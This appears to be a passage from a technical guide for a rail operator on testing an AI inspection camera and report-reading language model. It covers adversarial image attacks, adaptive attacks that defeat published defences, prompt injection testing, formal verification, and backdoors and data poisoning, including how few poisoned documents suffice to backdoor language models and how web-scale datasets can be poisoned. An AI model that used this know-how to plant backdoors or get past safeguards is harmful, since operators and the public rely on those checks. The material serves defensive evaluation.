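∇*L* ≈ (1 ÷ *n*) × the sum of ∇*L*(*f*(*t*ᵢ(*x*)), *y*) over *n* random conditions *t*ᵢ.

Researchers call this Expectation over Transformation.

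| Attack | What the attacker needs | Who might have it on the railway |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The model's design and parameters | The assessor, under the contract |
| Queries with scores | Many submissions and the score for each | A contractor with a demonstration copy that displays scores |
| Queries with final answers | Many submissions and the answer to each | A contractor with an ordinary user account |
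| Transferred | A similar model | A contractor who downloads the supplier's starting model |
| Physical | Access to the scene, and any of the above to compute a pattern | A contractor with paint |

The operator's clause lets the assessor fit a separate pattern to each photograph, pixel by pixel. No contractor could do that, so this part of the test is harsher than real conditions. But simulated paint may not shine or collect in cracks as real paint does. The operator could check both differences by painting the most successful patterns on scrap rails with known defects and running the inspection train past them.

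### AutoAttack and the worst result on each photograph

Any single search for adversarial inputs can fail, so testers combine several. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced the best-known combination, AutoAttack, which is designed to run without manual tuning. Two of its four attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically and differ in their loss functions. The third searches for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and uses only the model's output scores.

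AutoAttack counts a picture as correct only if the model withstands all four attacks on it. Suppose attack A leaves 1,800 of the operator's 3,000 photographs correct and attack B leaves 1,900, but only 1,500 survive both. Robust accuracy is then 50%. The average of the two results, about 62%, does not describe a realistic outcome, because an attacker who has both methods will use whichever works on each photograph. Even the result of the stronger attack alone, 60%, is too high, because B defeats 300 photographs that A does not.

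The unaltered photograph also belongs in the comparison, because a defect that the camera misses without any attack still counts as a miss. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) scores each picture by its worst result across the clean version and four attacks.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models whose defences involved no randomness. For all but one, they measured lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. One model had 89.48% accuracy under the first version of PGD and 35.82% under Square Attack, but 0% under each of the other two attacks. Averaging the four results would have given about 31%, even though an attacker could make the model misclassify every picture.

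That 89.48% shows how a poor choice of loss can ruin a test. When a model is almost certain of its answer, the gradient of the usual loss can become so small that the computer rounds it to zero. A developer could cause this by multiplying all of a model's raw scores by 1,000, which changes none of its answers. Croce and Hein's alternative loss divides one difference between raw scores by another, so the multiplication cancels out.

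However, the alternative loss compares the highest score with the third highest, and the version in AutoAttack also uses the fourth. The rail camera has only two classes, "defect" and "sound", so AutoAttack cannot run on it unchanged. The assessor could instead push down the raw "defect" score, which the software later converts into a percentage. A supplier that reports an AutoAttack result for a two-class product should explain which version it ran.

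The attack budget in the operator's clause is also too small for this. AutoAttack can take 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries per picture, while the clause allows 1,000 queries. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, object to capping attackers at fewer than several thousand steps, because a defence that only slows the search is no more robust. The operator should raise its figure or apply it only to attacks that don't use gradients.

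### Why a failed attack is weak evidence

A failed attack may only mean that the search missed a harmful change, and only a mathematical proof can rule that out. The most common reason for missing one is a masked gradient, which gives the search no useful direction. For example, if the supplier's software rounds the "defect" score to the nearest 10%, a tiny change to the photograph usually leaves the score unchanged, so the gradient is zero and PGD stays where it started. The camera would look highly robust, but a contractor could fool it with paint as easily as before.

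Athalye and colleagues describe three ways a defence can obscure the gradient. Some defences include a step, such as rounding, that has no useful gradient. Others add randomness, so the gradient points in a different direction each time. A third kind passes the picture through so many stages that the gradient becomes too small or too large to use. Attackers can get around all three. For example, if the software compresses a photograph before classifying it, the attacker can run the compression as usual but ignore it when computing the gradient. Because the compressed picture looks much like the original, the direction is only slightly wrong at each step, and the attack can still succeed over many steps.

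Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a single 2018 conference to find out how common the problem was. All nine supposedly withstood white-box attack, but seven relied on masked gradients. The researchers defeated six of these seven completely and the other partly, within the limits that the developers had chosen. One defence resized pictures at random, and its developers had called a stronger attack "computationally impossible". The researchers carried out that attack and reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0%.

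The two defences that withstood attack both used adversarial training, in which developers attack the model while training it and teach it the right answers to the altered pictures. This gives little protection if the attack used in training is weak. One of the seven broken defences combined adversarial training with a special coding of pixel values. Its reported accuracy under attack was 80%, but the true figure was at most 30%, which is worse than adversarial training achieved without the coding.

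After these results, researchers began to test their defences with adaptive attacks, which the tester designs for one particular defence after studying how it works. This was an improvement, but Tramèr and colleagues got past all 13 defences they took from leading conferences, nearly all of which had already faced adaptive attacks by their own developers. They chose the 13 to illustrate different ideas, so the result is not an estimate of how many defences fail in general. It does show that an adaptive attack by a defence's own developers can be far too weak.

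One of the 13 defences, k-Winners-Take-All, makes a model's output change abruptly so that its gradients are useless to an attacker. Its developers reported 50.0% accuracy under attack for one model. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 slightly different copies of each picture, and accuracy fell to 0.16%. For another model with the same defence, the developers reported 52.4%. Less specialised tests also produced lower figures. AutoAttack gave 18.50%, and RobustBench now lists 7.40% after more runs of two of AutoAttack's components. A tester who stopped at either earlier figure would have greatly overestimated the model's accuracy under attack.

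Checks that reject suspicious pictures can fail in the same way. Another of the 13 defences tested whether the model's answer stayed the same after a little noise was added, and reportedly detected 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues altered each picture to bring the model's internal scores close to those for an ordinary picture from another class. The model misclassified every altered picture, and the check detected none of them. For the rail camera, the assessor must therefore attack the model together with the software that reports a photograph as unusable. Nolte and colleagues point out that the AI Act's robustness and cybersecurity duties for high-risk uses also apply to whole systems, whereas most research tests models alone.

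Adaptive attacks take time, and nobody can fully standardise them. RobustBench argues that a standard test is mostly accurate without adaptive attacks if the models meet certain conditions, such as having no random parts and not solving an optimisation problem for each picture. Its main list gives this some support, since the best known figure is more than one point below AutoAttack's for only 4 of the 98 defended models. But many of the others may never have faced a serious adaptive attack, and a supplier's product has probably had less scrutiny than a published model. The operator needs both kinds of test, the standard one to compare bidders and the adaptive one to decide on acceptance.

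### How robust the best models are

RobustBench's main table uses CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures of ten kinds of object, and lets the attacker change each pixel by up to 8 levels out of 255. An ordinary model gets 94.78% of the clean pictures right and none after attack. The best defended model gets 93.68% of the clean pictures right and 73.71% after attack, up from 44.04% after attack for a well-known adversarially trained model from 2018.

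Accuracy under attack is lower on harder datasets. With 100 kinds of object instead of ten, the best entry reaches 42.66%. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs, and with a limit of 4 levels, the highest result reviewed in Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026) is 62.12%, from a model that gets 78.80% of clean pictures right. The 62.12% comes from AutoAttack alone and may be too high, since an adaptive attack on CIFAR-10 cut the accuracy of a model with the same type of defence from 75.28% to 73.10%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a different model first on ImageNet.

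Recent papers also vary in how they run the standard test. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* leaves out one of AutoAttack's four attacks and uses a quarter of the CIFAR pictures, which makes its figures about half a point higher than RobustBench's. The difference hardly matters for a ranking, but it equals 15 photographs in the operator's test and could decide whether a camera passes.

Defending a model against adversarial inputs can make it much less accurate on clean data. Bunzel compared 30 defended ImageNet models with ordinary models of the same design and found that the defended ones were 8.52 points less accurate on average. Only one did better than its ordinary counterpart, by 0.39 points. If a rail camera that found 97% of defects lost 8.5 points, it would find only 88.5%, well below the operator's clean target of 95%. The loss could be different with two classes instead of 1,000,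 so the operator should ask bidders for clean results with and without the defence.

These figures do not apply to painted patterns, and each covers only one kind of small change. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports an average gap of 23.5 points across ten models when it takes the worst case over several kinds. The benchmark is also getting old. Bunzel notes that its newest model dates from 2024 and its image datasets have not changed for years.

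### Checks that expose a weak test

A tester can look for signs that an attack is not working properly. Most of the checks below come from Athalye and colleagues, and they take little work compared with the main test.

| Check | Result if the attack works | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Attack an ordinary, undefended model | Accuracy falls close to zero | The undefended model looks robust |
| Raise the limit in stages, for example from 5% to 10% and 20% of the rail surface | Robust accuracy keeps falling | It stays level |
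| Remove the limit altogether | The system fails on every photograph | Some photographs survive |
| Use more steps and more starting points | The result hardly changes | Robust accuracy falls further |
| Compare one large step with many small ones | Many small steps do better | One step does better |
| Try 100,000 random changes | They find nothing that the search missed | They find new failures |
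| Compare attacks with and without access to the model | Full access does at least as well | Attacks without access do better |

With no limit on how much the image can be changed, the attacker could turn a photograph of a cracked rail into one of a sound rail, and no working system could still give the original answer. If the search for an input that changes the system's answer fails even then, the search is faulty.

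The number of attack steps can decide whether a system passes an acceptance test. Suppose that the camera still finds 2,500 of the 3,000 defects after 100 steps, above the 2,437 in the operator's clause, but only 2,300 after 1,000 steps. The supplier would prefer to stop at 100. The contract should require the assessor to continue until more steps and new starting points make almost no difference. The assessor should also vary the step size, because Croce and Hein found that PGD with a fixed step size often stops improving after a few steps, well short of the best attack.

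Some warning signs are visible in a supplier's own report. In the developers' own published results for the pixel-coding defence, attacks transferred from another model reduced accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%. An attacker with full access should never do worse than one without it, so a careful reader could have spotted the problem before anyone broke the defence.

Testers need to run systems with random parts more than once on each input. Tramèr and colleagues found that one of the 13 defences they tested misclassified unaltered pictures 5 to 10% of the time by chance. An attacker could beat it by submitting the same picture repeatedly. On the railway, a contractor could similarly request new inspections until the camera marked the repair as "sound".

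Passing all the checks doesn't show that the attack was strong enough. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that researchers had begun to treat five of these signs as a conclusive test, although some masked gradients produce none of them. *Auto-ART* describes an automatic check that recognised 11 of 12 known cases, which is a good result but from a very small sample. An assessor can use such tools to reject a bad test quickly, but accepting a test requires somebody to study how the product works and try hard to break it. Even a thorough attempt is unlikely to find a backdoor, because the tester has no reason to try the particular trigger that the attacker chose.

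### When the inputs are text and documents

Suppose the operator also buys a language model that reads contractors' repair reports and decides which repairs an inspector should visit. Language models face two main kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model break its rules. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a repair report, to make the model work against the person using it.

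Published tests of defences against these attacks have repeated the mistakes made with images. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences, most of which had developers who reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The earlier tests had relied largely on fixed collections of known attacks, or on automatic searches not adapted to the defence. The researchers used different tasks for different defences, so their figures cannot be used to rank the 12.

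A supplier's near-perfect score on a public list of attacks is poor evidence of robustness, especially if its developers used the same list to build the defence. The list is still useful for checking that an update has not reintroduced an old weakness. For acceptance testing, the assessor needs new attacks, written after the supplier has finalised the product and explained how its defences work.

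People should write some of the adversarial inputs. In a competition with more than 500 participants, human attackers succeeded in every scenario that Nasr and colleagues set. On a subset of the scenarios, they compared the participants with an automatic search, which succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants as a group succeeded 100% of the time. This suggests that testers who spend their whole budget on computing time would miss attacks that people can find. It does not show that one person would beat the software, because hundreds of people had more chances than a single program.

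The perturbation set also needs a different definition for text. Brightness levels can show how large a change to a picture is, but in text the single word "not" can reverse the meaning. The operator should list what the attacker controls. A contractor might control the free-text fields and attachments of its own reports, up to a stated length, but not the operator's instructions or other contractors' reports. The attacker may make any change within those bounds, however odd it looks, as long as the report still describes the same bad repair. The assessor should test with the real file types, because the software that extracts text from a document may pass on words that a human reader would never see.

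It is also harder to judge whether an attack has succeeded. The camera's answer is either right or wrong, but a language model's reply may be evasive or only partly harmful. Many testers use a second model to grade the replies. Nasr and colleagues warn that this grader can be fooled too, and they checked their own successful attacks by hand. The operator can avoid much of the problem by judging attacks by what the system does instead of what it writes. An attack then succeeds if the system leaves a bad repair off the inspection list, whatever explanation it gives.

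The contract should also state how many attempts the attacker gets. A contractor may be able to revise and resubmit a report, and the same model can give different answers to the same text. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A supplier that reports the rate per attempt would state 1% for the same system.

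Finally, the assessor should run ordinary reports through the same defences, because a filter that blocks every report stops every attack but leaves the inspectors to read everything themselves. Nasr and colleagues found that many successful attacks looked so harmless that a filter could hardly catch them without also blocking many legitimate documents. The operator therefore needs a limit on wrongly blocked reports, as it has for false alarms from the camera.

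## Mathematical guarantees and their limits

A certified bound is a mathematical guarantee that no change within a stated limit alters the output. The proof covers every such change, while an attack can try only some of them. If each of a photograph's million pixels can be up to 2 brightness levels lighter or darker, the photograph has 5 to the power of a million possible versions, and someone who attacks the rail camera for a month will try almost none of them.

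Weak attacks make a system look more robust than it is, whereas proof methods often make it look less robust because they fail to prove things that are true. Suppose that, for one set of changes, the camera still finds 2,500 of the 3,000 defects after the strongest attacks, and a program proves that 2,100 of those defects cannot be hidden by any change in the set. Robust accuracy on these photographs is then between 70% and 83.3%, because it is unknown whether some change in the set could hide any of the other 400 defects the camera found.

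### How a program proves something about a network

A verifier, as researchers call such a program, needs the property as a formula. For a photograph of a defect with a perturbation set *S*, the property could be

score(*x*′) > cut-off for every altered photograph *x*′ in *S*.

The verifier looks for a counterexample, a photograph in *S* whose score is at or below the cut-off. If it can show that none exists, the property holds. If it finds one, anyone can check it by running the model on that photograph.

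Most of a neural network's calculations are sums of numbers multiplied by fixed weights, which are easy to reason about. The difficulty comes from the switches between them, usually "ReLUs", which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Each switch has two cases, so 300 switches have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that checking properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network.

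Verifiers avoid most of the combinations by calculating bounds. Take a tiny network with one input *x*, which can vary from −1 to 1, and two switches, *a* = max(0, *x*) and *b* = max(0, −*x*). The margin by which its score exceeds the cut-off is

*m* = 1.5 − *a* − *b*.

Both *a* and *b* lie between 0 and 1, so *m* is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. This bound is too loose to prove that *m* stays positive, because it is calculated with *a* and *b* both equal to 1, which is impossible. The verifier therefore splits the problem in two. If *x* is zero or more, *b* is 0, and if *x* is zero or less, *a* is 0. In both cases *m* is at least 0.5. The two cases cover every input, so the property holds.

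In a larger network, the verifier carries the bounds from layer to layer and splits only the switches that could still be on or off. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the switches was often enough to settle the rest.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it always reaches a definite answer given enough time. Calculating bounds without splitting is sound but incomplete, since in the example above it would have to return "unknown" for a true property. Buyers should care more about soundness, because a false proof could put an unsafe system into service, while an "unknown" wastes some computing time.

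### The collision-avoidance networks

The 45 neural networks of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, became the standard example for verification because they are small and their safety rules are easy to state. Each has 300 ReLU units, five inputs and five outputs, which range from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. One rule is that a network must never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. A proof that a network obeys this rule covers every combination of inputs in those situations. Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but could still have missed one where it gave unsafe advice.

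In 2017, Katz and colleagues' verifier took 4.6 days in total to prove one rule for 41 of the networks, and ran out of time on the other four. Verifiers have since become much faster. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three verifiers each settled all 186 combinations of rule and network, with a limit of 116 seconds per combination. They found 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples.

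### How large a network the verifiers can handle

Eleven teams entered 13 verifiers in the 2026 competition, up from eight teams in the previous year's, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. Its results varied widely between types of network:

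| Networks | Parameters in each | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers, a newer type of image model | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 905,000 to 1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

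VGG-16 is about 10,000 times the size of an ACAS Xu network, yet α,β-CROWN solved all the VGG-16 problems. It left many problems undecided for the vision transformers, which are much smaller than VGG-16. Parameter count is therefore a poor guide to difficulty, which also depends on the network's design, its training and the size of the permitted changes. Some of the VGG-16 problems allowed changes to only a single pixel. No network in the competition came close to the 30 billion parameters of the largest models in *VLM-RobustBench*.

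Developers can train a network so that a verifier's bounds stay tight, but a buyer who insists on such a network must accept lower accuracy, even on clean inputs. Ladner and colleagues give results for networks trained by a leading method of this kind on CIFAR-10, the set of tiny pictures that RobustBench uses. One network got 57.19% of the clean pictures right, compared with 93.68% for RobustBench's best defended model. α,β-CROWN could certify the network's answers on 35.49% of the pictures against changes of up to 8 levels per pixel.

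Even these networks can be hard to verify. For one of them, with changes of up to 2 levels, α,β-CROWN certified 60.28% of the pictures and timed out on another 14.33% after 1,000 seconds each. Robust accuracy could therefore be between about 60% and 75%.

Verifiers also have bugs. Eight of the 13 verifiers in the competition gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. The winner had one such answer and the last-placed verifier had 955, partly because of a late bug that spoiled its counterexamples. An invalid counterexample is easy to detect by running the model, but a false proof is harder to detect. The verifier ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. ACT may be better at these, but the designers had removed most problems with known counterexamples, so the competition had little chance of exposing a false proof.

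A buyer should have a second, independently written verifier repeat any important proof. Vibecheck, a competition runner-up, gave no incorrect answers, although its developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding tool.

### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoid analysing the network at all. They add random noise to many copies of a picture, let the model classify each copy, and take the most common answer. The method works like this:

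1. The developers choose a noise level σ and train the model on pictures with that much noise.
2. To certify a picture, a program makes 100 noisy copies and notes the model's most common answer.
3. It makes 100,000 new noisy copies and counts how often the model gives the same answer.
4. From this count it calculates *p*, a lower bound, at 99.9% confidence, on the probability of that answer for a noisy copy.
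5. If *p* is above one half, the program certifies the answer within a radius of *R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*). Otherwise it abstains.

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. If σ is 0.5 and *p* is 0.99, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is about 2.33 and *R* is about 1.16. *R* is a Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels, with pixel values running from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

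The guarantee works because altering the picture only shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues proved that a shift of distance *d* reduces the probability of the original answer to no less than

Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d* ÷ σ).

In the example, a shift of 1 leaves the original answer with at least Φ(0.33), or about 63%, of the vote, so it still wins. At a shift of 1.16, the guaranteed share falls to 50% and the answer could change. The proof uses only the model's answers, so it applies to a network of any size or design.

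A radius of 1.16 is small compared with the change a painted pattern makes to an image. Cohen and colleagues calculate that a radius of 1 allows an attacker to change one pixel by 255 levels, 100 pixels by 25 or 1,000 pixels by 8. If the repair contractor's paint changed 10,000 pixels by 100 levels each, the distance would be about 39.

The guarantee is also statistical. Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so up to about three of 3,000 certificates could be false on average. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the pictures harder to recognise. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues got these results:

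| Noise level σ | Correct on clean pictures | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% within a radius of 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 57% | 37% within a radius of 1 |
| 1 | 44% | 12% within a radius of 3 |

These figures date from 2019, and newer models may do better, but more noise still means less detail. On the railway, noise would probably hide hairline cracks first.

The certificate applies to the result of the vote, so the product must also take a vote every time it is used. With σ at 0.25, the classifier abstained on 12% of ImageNet pictures when it voted over 100 copies and on 1% when it voted over 10,000. An attacker can also force abstentions with changes slightly smaller than the certified radius. The operator should count an abstention on a usable photograph as a failure, as it does with other refusals. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*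 (2020) adapts the method to wrong labels in training data.

### What a guarantee leaves open

A proof covers only the changes in the stated set, which can be much smaller than its description suggests. In the 2026 competition, one set of problems concerned camera movement, and the winner proved 93 of the 100 properties. But the movements, for example 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees, were far smaller than a camera on a moving train would undergo.

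For images, each proof normally also covers only one photograph. Certifying 2,100 of the operator's 3,000 photographs would not guarantee anything about the next defect on the line, so the operator would still need a margin for sampling error.

The formula being verified may be wrong. One ACAS Xu rule required that "clear of conflict" never be the lowest-rated advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Katz and colleagues found counterexamples in 35 networks, but the behaviour was acceptable because the networks are meant to favour repeating their previous advice. A formula that permits bad behaviour is more dangerous than one that forbids acceptable behaviour. If an inspector has labelled a cracked rail "sound", a verifier may prove that the camera will keep giving that wrong answer. Proving that a network gives the intended advice also does not show that two aircraft following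 it will avoid a collision.

Rounding errors can also undermine a proof. Computers store most numbers with limited precision, and the order of additions can slightly change the result. Katz and colleagues kept these errors small in their verifier but acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness. A verifier can allow for its own rounding and still be wrong about the product, whose computer may round differently. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that change their behaviour when they detect such differences. Every verifier the researchers tested gave wrong results for these networks.

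Even an honest supplier may compress the verified model to fit the train's computer, or change the software that resizes photographs. The proof then no longer covers the system the operator is using. The contract should identify the exact model file, arithmetic and image processing that the proof covers, and require a new assessment if any of them changes.

### When to demand a guarantee

A buyer who wants proofs can refer to ISO/IEC 24029-2, a 2023 standard on using formal methods, such as the verifiers described above, to assess the robustness of neural networks. According to ISO/IEC's draft of the next part, which covers statistical methods, formal methods can demonstrate that a network maintains its performance under "locally varying conditions", while statistical methods explore those conditions more widely. The draft also refers readers to the 2023 standard for the effects of changed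 arithmetic and reordered calculations. A contract that cites the standard should still state which property the supplier must prove, for which set of changes, and for what share of cases.

Proofs are most worth demanding when a system has few inputs with known limits, experts can write the safety rule as a formula, and even a rare failure would be serious. ACAS Xu fits this description, as do some maintenance systems, such as the networks in the table that estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts. The 17 counterexamples for those networks may be as useful to a buyer as the 45 proofs, because each gives the supplier an input on which the network breaks a rule.

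Some rules require an output to move in only one direction as an input increases. If the operator bought a system that predicts rail breaks, it could demand proof that heavier traffic, with everything else equal, never lowers the predicted risk. In *Vers la certification des systèmes avioniques basés sur l'apprentissage automatique*, a thesis written with Airbus, Vidot (2022) checked such a rule on a network that estimates an aircraft's braking distance. The method calculates upper and lower bounds on the share of possible inputs that break the rule, so it is useful even when the rule does not always hold.

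For the rail camera, testing is a better use of money than a mathematical guarantee. Painted patterns are far larger than the changes most published guarantees cover, and a camera trained for certification might miss the operator's target of 95% on clean photographs. The operator would learn more from searching longer for attacks and from testing the camera on painted scrap rails and photographs taken on foggy mornings.

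Simulated fog could be an exception, because a single number, the visibility, controls it. A verifier might be able to prove that the camera finds a particular defect at every simulated visibility from 100 to 500 metres, whereas the operator's test tries only one visibility per photograph. In the 2026 competition, six verifiers solved all 72 problems in a similar set, in which a few settings controlled how a program distorted handwritten digits. Those pictures were much simpler than photographs of rails. A proof about simulated fog would also not replace tests in real fog.

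In aviation, the NASA report *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) treats formal methods as one source of evidence, alongside evidence about requirements, data, performance and the finished software. It does not specify how much evidence is enough. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) also considers run-time assurance, in which a monitor watches the learned system in use and can switch to a safer backup.

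If the operator demands proofs, the supplier should report how many cases the verifier proved, disproved and left undecided, and name the verifier and its time limit. Undecided cases should count as failures, because otherwise a supplier could improve its score by stopping the verifier before it found a counterexample.

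## Testing for poisoned training data and backdoors

Attack searches and mathematical proofs cover changes that a tester can describe. An attacker who plants a backdoor keeps its trigger secret, so the operator also has to examine the training data and how the supplier uses it to build the model.

Suppose an employee who labels photographs for the subcontractor takes bribes from a repair contractor. This employee can add, alter or relabel any of the subcontractor's 40,000 photographs but cannot change the other 160,000 or the training program. A dishonest supplier could do much more, and some of the tests below are useless against one.

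### How poison changes a model

If an employee relabels thousands of cracked rails as "sound", the model learns to give cracks lower scores and misses more of them everywhere. The operator's held-back test can catch this because the employee never had access to its 3,000 photographs. If the detection rate fell from 95% to 90%, the model would miss about 150 more defects, far more than chance could explain.

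Poisoning that targets a few cases is harder to notice. Suppose the relabelled photographs all show one type of rail joint, which accounts for 30 of the 3,000 defects in the test. A camera that misses all 30 can still find 2,850 of the others and pass. Separate results for each type of joint would expose the problem if someone asked for them.

A backdoor need not affect any result in the test. Take a much simplified model that computes

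score = 4 × *crack* − 6 × *mark*,

where *crack* and *mark* are 1 if the photograph shows a crack or a small yellow mark and 0 if it doesn't. The cut-off is 2. An ordinary cracked rail scores 4, so the model reports a defect. A cracked rail with the mark scores −2 and passes as sound. In every photograph without the mark, the second term is zero, so a million more such photographs would reveal nothing about it.

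The trigger can also be something already in the scene. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who leave the pictures unchanged and relabel those that contain, for example, a red car. On the railway, the trigger could be a particular make of rail clip. In "clean-label" attacks, the attacker alters pictures but every label looks correct, so checking the labels does not reveal the attack.

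### How many poisoned examples an attacker needs

Most earlier studies expressed the amount of poison as a share of the training data, which suggests that a large dataset protects a model by diluting the poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They gave larger models proportionally more text and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each poisoned document combined the opening of an ordinary document, a trigger phrase and several hundred random words or word fragments.

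They then gave each model 300 prompts with and without the trigger and measured perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. A rise of more than 50 meant noticeably garbled text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 in models of every size, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. When the researchers fine-tuned existing models, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

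However, the planted behaviour was simple, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether it would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. The figure of 250 also comes from language models and may be wrong for a camera. If it did apply, the employee would have to poison only 250 of the subcontractor's 40,000 photographs, or one in 160.

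Attackers can also poison data that the supplier did not buy. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to do this and examines their feasibility on ten popular datasets. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses. When the domain behind an address expires, an attacker can buy it and serve different pictures to everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards. Other datasets are periodic copies of sites such as Wikipedia. An attacker who edits a page just before it is copied can get false text into the dataset, even if volunteers correct the page soon afterwards.

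In 2023, the researchers knew of no real attack of this kind on a web-scale dataset. They supplied a patch that lets the most popular download program check whether files have changed, and suggested copying pages in random order or waiting for moderators to undo bad edits. Since then, attackers seem to need far less poison. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate from the 2023 work that edits to Wikipedia could poison about 0.27% of a widely used training collection, which is about 1,700 times the share that was enough to poison their largest model. In January 2026, Reese and colleagues still described expired web addresses as a weakness. Poisoned pictures could compromise a rail camera built on a public image model, even if the camera's supplier never saw them.

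### Screening the data

A tester can start by having a second inspector relabel the photographs without seeing the first labels. One cracked rail labelled "sound" is probably an honest mistake, but forty mislabelled rails with the same yellow mark almost certainly aren't. The tester should look for features that the disputed photographs share, not just correct the labels.

Software can help when there are too many photographs to check by hand. Before a model computes a score, it converts each photograph into a list of internal numbers. "Spectral" methods take all the photographs with the same label and find the direction in which these lists vary most. Photographs of cracked rails with a yellow mark may lie far out in that direction, because the model has to treat them differently from photographs of rail that is actually sound. Rare but correctly labelled photographs, such as those of rail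 in a tunnel, may also lie far out, so a person still has to check what the software selects.

Some attacks can get past data screening, however thorough it is. Reese and colleagues summarise research in which poisoning 0.5% of the human preferences used to train a language model caused harmful behaviour, and simple searches for unusual data failed to prevent it. Souly and colleagues point to an attack that teaches a model to give a particular response to a particular prompt, although neither the prompt nor the response appears in the training text. An attacker can also leave the data alone and edit the model's parameters directly, and finding this kind of backdoor requires examining the model. Reese and colleagues describe one such attack on language models in which 15 clean examples and their poisoned versions were often enough to make the trigger work almost every time.

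### Inspecting the finished model

The largest published trial of such inspections is TrojAI, which the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) started in 2019. NIST prepared collections of clean and poisoned models and kept some of them secret. Research teams submitted programs that estimated the probability that each secret model contained a backdoor. The programs had to run without internet access or help from their authors.

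The teams settled on two main methods. In weight analysis, a program calculates statistics of a model's parameters, such as their averages and extremes, and compares them with those of models already known to be clean or poisoned. In trigger inversion, the program searches for one small change that makes the model give the same wrong answer on many different inputs. For the rail camera, this would be a single mark that makes the model miss cracks in hundreds of photographs. The search resembles the attack search for painted patterns, except that the same mark has to work in all the photographs.

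NIST eventually scored the programs mainly by AUC, the probability that a program gives a randomly chosen poisoned model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows published results for one weight-analysis method and the best trigger-inversion result in each round of tests.

| Type of model | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
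|---|---|---|
| Image classification | Not reported | 0.86 to 0.93 |
| Object detection | 0.75 | 0.93 and 0.96 |
| Language tasks, such as answering questions | 0.95 | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.95 and 0.99 | 1.00 in both rounds |
| Malware and network traffic | 0.72 to 0.99 | 0.71 and 0.99 |
| Large language models | Not reported | 1.00 |

The perfect score for large language models is less reassuring than it looks, because the triggers and planted replies were fixed strings of words and every trigger had to work more than 95% of the time. One team with a perfect score searched for the reply instead of the trigger. In a poisoned model, each word of a planted reply makes the next very likely, so the team's program tried every possible first word and looked for a chain of highly probable words. This method might well miss a backdoor that makes a model lie in different words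 each time.

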